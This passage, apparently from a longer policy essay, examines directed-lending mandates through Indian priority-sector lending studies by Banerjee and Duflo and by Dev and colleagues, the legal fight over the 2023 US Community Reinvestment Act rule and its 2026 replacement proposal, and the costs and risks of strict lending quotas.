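The newly eligible firms may have gained partly at the expense of smaller ones. The bank's priority lending stayed close to 40% of its credit, so they were competing with small firms for much the same pool. The small firms' credit limits grew more slowly after 1998, though Banerjee and Duflo's estimate of this slowdown falls just short of statistical significance. Credit limits also grew more slowly at firms that were never eligible, so part of the slowdown may reflect a general trend.

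In January 2000 the government in effect closed a loophole by narrowing the definition of priority lending again. The bank cut back lending to its larger clients, whose sales growth fell, but the small firms saw no detectable benefit. Their credit limits did not grow faster, as they should have if the lending had simply gone back to them. Banerjee and Duflo add that priority lending as a whole was shrinking in those years, which may have hidden a gain.

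There is less evidence that banks switch from one substitute to another. Axis Bank bought certificates after it stopped counting its disallowed crop loans, but that is one bank in one quarter. The best-measured switch is the one Yang found among Philippine importers, but that was customs fraud. No published study appears to follow a whole banking system before and after a regulator closed a route. The Philippine law of 2022 doesn't allow that comparison because it opened routes instead. The cost model's prediction that banks will move to the next cheapest option is plausible but largely untested in lending.

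### Why district output shows so little

Dev and colleagues found no significant effect on night-time light in most districts, which looks much less encouraging than Banerjee and Duflo's result. But they fitted a separate model to each district, using at most 23 quarterly readings, and could easily have missed a modest effect.

Dev and colleagues also used a second method, which they consider more robust. It pools the districts and measures how much light had risen some quarters after credit increased. Across the country, 10% more priority credit was associated with about 1.9% more light a year later. In the tenth of districts with the least priority credit, the figure was 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero. It reached 4.6% in districts just below the middle of the range and was 4.1% in the tenth with the most. The method adjusts for each district's recent trend, but banks may still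 lend more where they expect growth, so the credit may not have caused all of the increase in light.

Both studies can be right. Banerjee and Duflo compared two groups of firms sharing a roughly fixed amount of credit. If one firm grows because another got a smaller loan, the first firm's accounts show a gain, but the district's total output may hardly change. The firms they studied were also established manufacturers in the late 1990s. Much of today's priority credit goes to farming, which satellites barely detect. Dev and colleagues also suggest that other constraints may matter more now that credit has expanded.

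The satellite light measure has further weaknesses. Growth brings dust and pollution, which dim the light that reaches the satellite, and an unusual monsoon can distort a whole quarter's readings. At state level, though, light tracks official output figures closely, with a correlation of 0.91 across the country.

Both studies estimate the effects of priority credit, but neither estimates what happens when a regulator closes a substitute. There is some evidence on one repair, the extra weight that the Reserve Bank has given since 2021–22 to new loans in underserved districts. Dev and colleagues find that priority credit has grown faster in those districts than elsewhere, but they don't attribute this growth to the weights because they have too little data from before the change. If the weights did cause it, they moved credit towards districts where, by the paper's estimates, it adds least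 to output. For those districts, Dev and colleagues recommend combining credit with roads, skills and access to markets.

### Rewriting the US rules

American regulators first wrote rules for the Community Reinvestment Act in 1978 and rewrote them in 1995. Under the early rules, examiners focused largely on process, such as how a bank surveyed local needs and whether its directors reviewed the results. Under the 1995 rules, examiners judged performance instead, so paperwork alone no longer earned a good rating. But the new rules also let banks count purchased mortgages in full, the substitute that Brevoort studied.

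Another gap grew as banking moved online. Examiners look mainly at the areas around a bank's branches, so a bank that lends nationwide from a few offices can make most of its loans outside those areas. The OCC overhauled its rules alone in 2020 and withdrew the new version in 2021. In October 2023 it joined the FDIC and the Federal Reserve in issuing a rule under which examiners would have assessed large banks' retail lending wherever it took place, as well as their deposit accounts.

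Banking associations sued the following February. They argued that the act covers only credit, and only in communities where a bank has a physical presence. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Texas court grants preliminary injunction, pausing CRA final rule implementation* (2024), published by one of the plaintiffs, they also complained that banks would have to guess which areas and products examiners would assess. The agencies replied that a bank's "entire community", the phrase used in the act, includes everywhere it serves customers.

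The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas sided with the banks in *Texas Bankers Association v. Office of the Comptroller* (2024), three days before the rule was due to take effect. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk found that the banks would probably win on both points of law. He noted that regulators had never claimed the power to assess lending everywhere, and that four proposals in Congress to make such a change had failed.

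The banks cited an OCC estimate that complying would cost $91.8 million in the first year. The OCC later explained that this was an upper limit, which assumed that banks had to comply in full within twelve months. About $82 million of it was for large banks to collect data on where their depositors live. The agencies wanted the court to compare such sums with the banks' total expenses. The judge declined because, under the appeals court's precedents, the size of a cost matters less than whether the bank can ever recover it. His ruling therefore doesn't show that the rule's costs would have exceeded its benefits.

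The OCC and FDIC have since changed sides, and in July 2026 their lawyers asked the same court to strike down the 2023 rule as it applies to them, on the ground that it exceeded their authority. Their proposed judgment would also stop them from assessing retail lending beyond the areas around a bank's branches in any later rule. If the court agrees, a future administration could not close this gap at either agency without a new statute or a successful legal challenge. The case against the Federal Reserve continues, according to Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026), though the Fed has said it also intends to rescind the rule.

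The replacement that the two agencies proposed on 31 July would apply the full rules to fewer banks. The threshold for a large bank would rise from about $1.65 billion in assets to $10 billion. The agencies estimate that 376 large banks would move to the middle category and 798 banks in the middle would become small banks, which examiners assess on lending alone, according to a summary by the law firm Covington (2026). *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend* (Sweet, 2026) reports that this would leave 86 banks, about 3% of the total, under the full rules.

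The agencies say this will relieve community banks of unnecessary work. They would also tighten one easy way to earn credit: a large bank's grant would count only if the recipient spends no more than 15% of it on administration. Jesse Van Tol, who heads a coalition of community groups, told Sweet that he expected significant drops in activity in rural areas. Many groups in the coalition receive such grants, so they have money at stake. Ceres, an environmental investor group, asked the agencies in its *Comment in Opposition to OCC and FDIC Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) to withdraw the plan until they had analysed its effect on poorer communities.

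Nobody knows whether the 2023 rule would have produced more lending, but its history shows that a regulator can identify a gap, spend years writing a rule to close it, and still lack the legal power to do so.

### What strict quotas cost

The banks' reluctance is partly justified. Banerjee and Duflo calculated in earlier work that four Indian state-owned banks spent about 1.5 rupees more on staff and administration per 100 rupees of priority loans than per 100 rupees of other loans. The bank in their later study charged priority borrowers the same interest as everyone else, so it could not pass the extra cost on to them. Priority loans made up 40% of its credit, so the extra cost comes to 0.6 rupees per 100 rupees of all lending, about a tenth of the gap between what it charged borrowers and what it paid depositors.

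A strict quota may also push a bank to lend to weaker borrowers. Banerjee and Duflo think it plausible that the bank they studied had to do this to reach 40%, though they didn't measure how many more loans went bad. In the Philippines, some banks avoided farm lending in 2019 because low rice prices had cut farmers' incomes, according to ACPC's *2019 Compliance of the Banking Sector to RA10000 Report*. A penalty high enough to overcome that reluctance would have left some farmers with debts they could not repay.

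A bank officer can hide a bad loan, at least for a while, by lending the failing firm more money. Officers at Indian state banks had a reason to do this, because their banks had to report every default to a government watchdog. In 2000, the watchdog opened 1,380 investigations of bank officers, 55% of which ended in major sanctions. Consistent with such lending, Banerjee and Duflo found a much weaker link between loans and profits across all firms than for the extra credit that followed the 1998 reform, which suggests that some of the least productive firms were getting the most credit. This could happen without a quota, but a quota adds another reason, since a loan that keeps a failing firm in business still counts toward it.

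Other research that Dev and colleagues review suggests that credit went to weak projects. In Belarus, directed lending financed lower-yielding projects and led firms to hoard capital. A 2024 study by Manaresi and Pierri found that losing credit harms a firm's productivity more than gaining credit helps it, so a rule that merely moves loans from one firm to another could leave the economy worse off. Dev and colleagues estimate that 10% more priority credit brings 1.9% more output. They compare this with a 2.9% gain from the same increase in public investment, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods.

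On the other hand, Banerjee and Duflo estimated that an extra rupee of credit raised a firm's profit before interest by 1.05 rupees, 70 times the added administrative cost. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the mandate's benefit to those firms exceeded its administrative cost. But the firms were already the bank's clients, and the bank probably gave the largest increases to those it knew to be safe. A quota that forces a bank to find new smallholders would cost more per loan and might bring smaller gains.

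Dev and colleagues would keep India's sub-targets for small farmers, micro enterprises and disadvantaged groups, remove most other categories from the priority list, and lower the overall target to match. Banks could no longer count many of the easier loans they now use to meet the quota, but the quota would require less lending in total.
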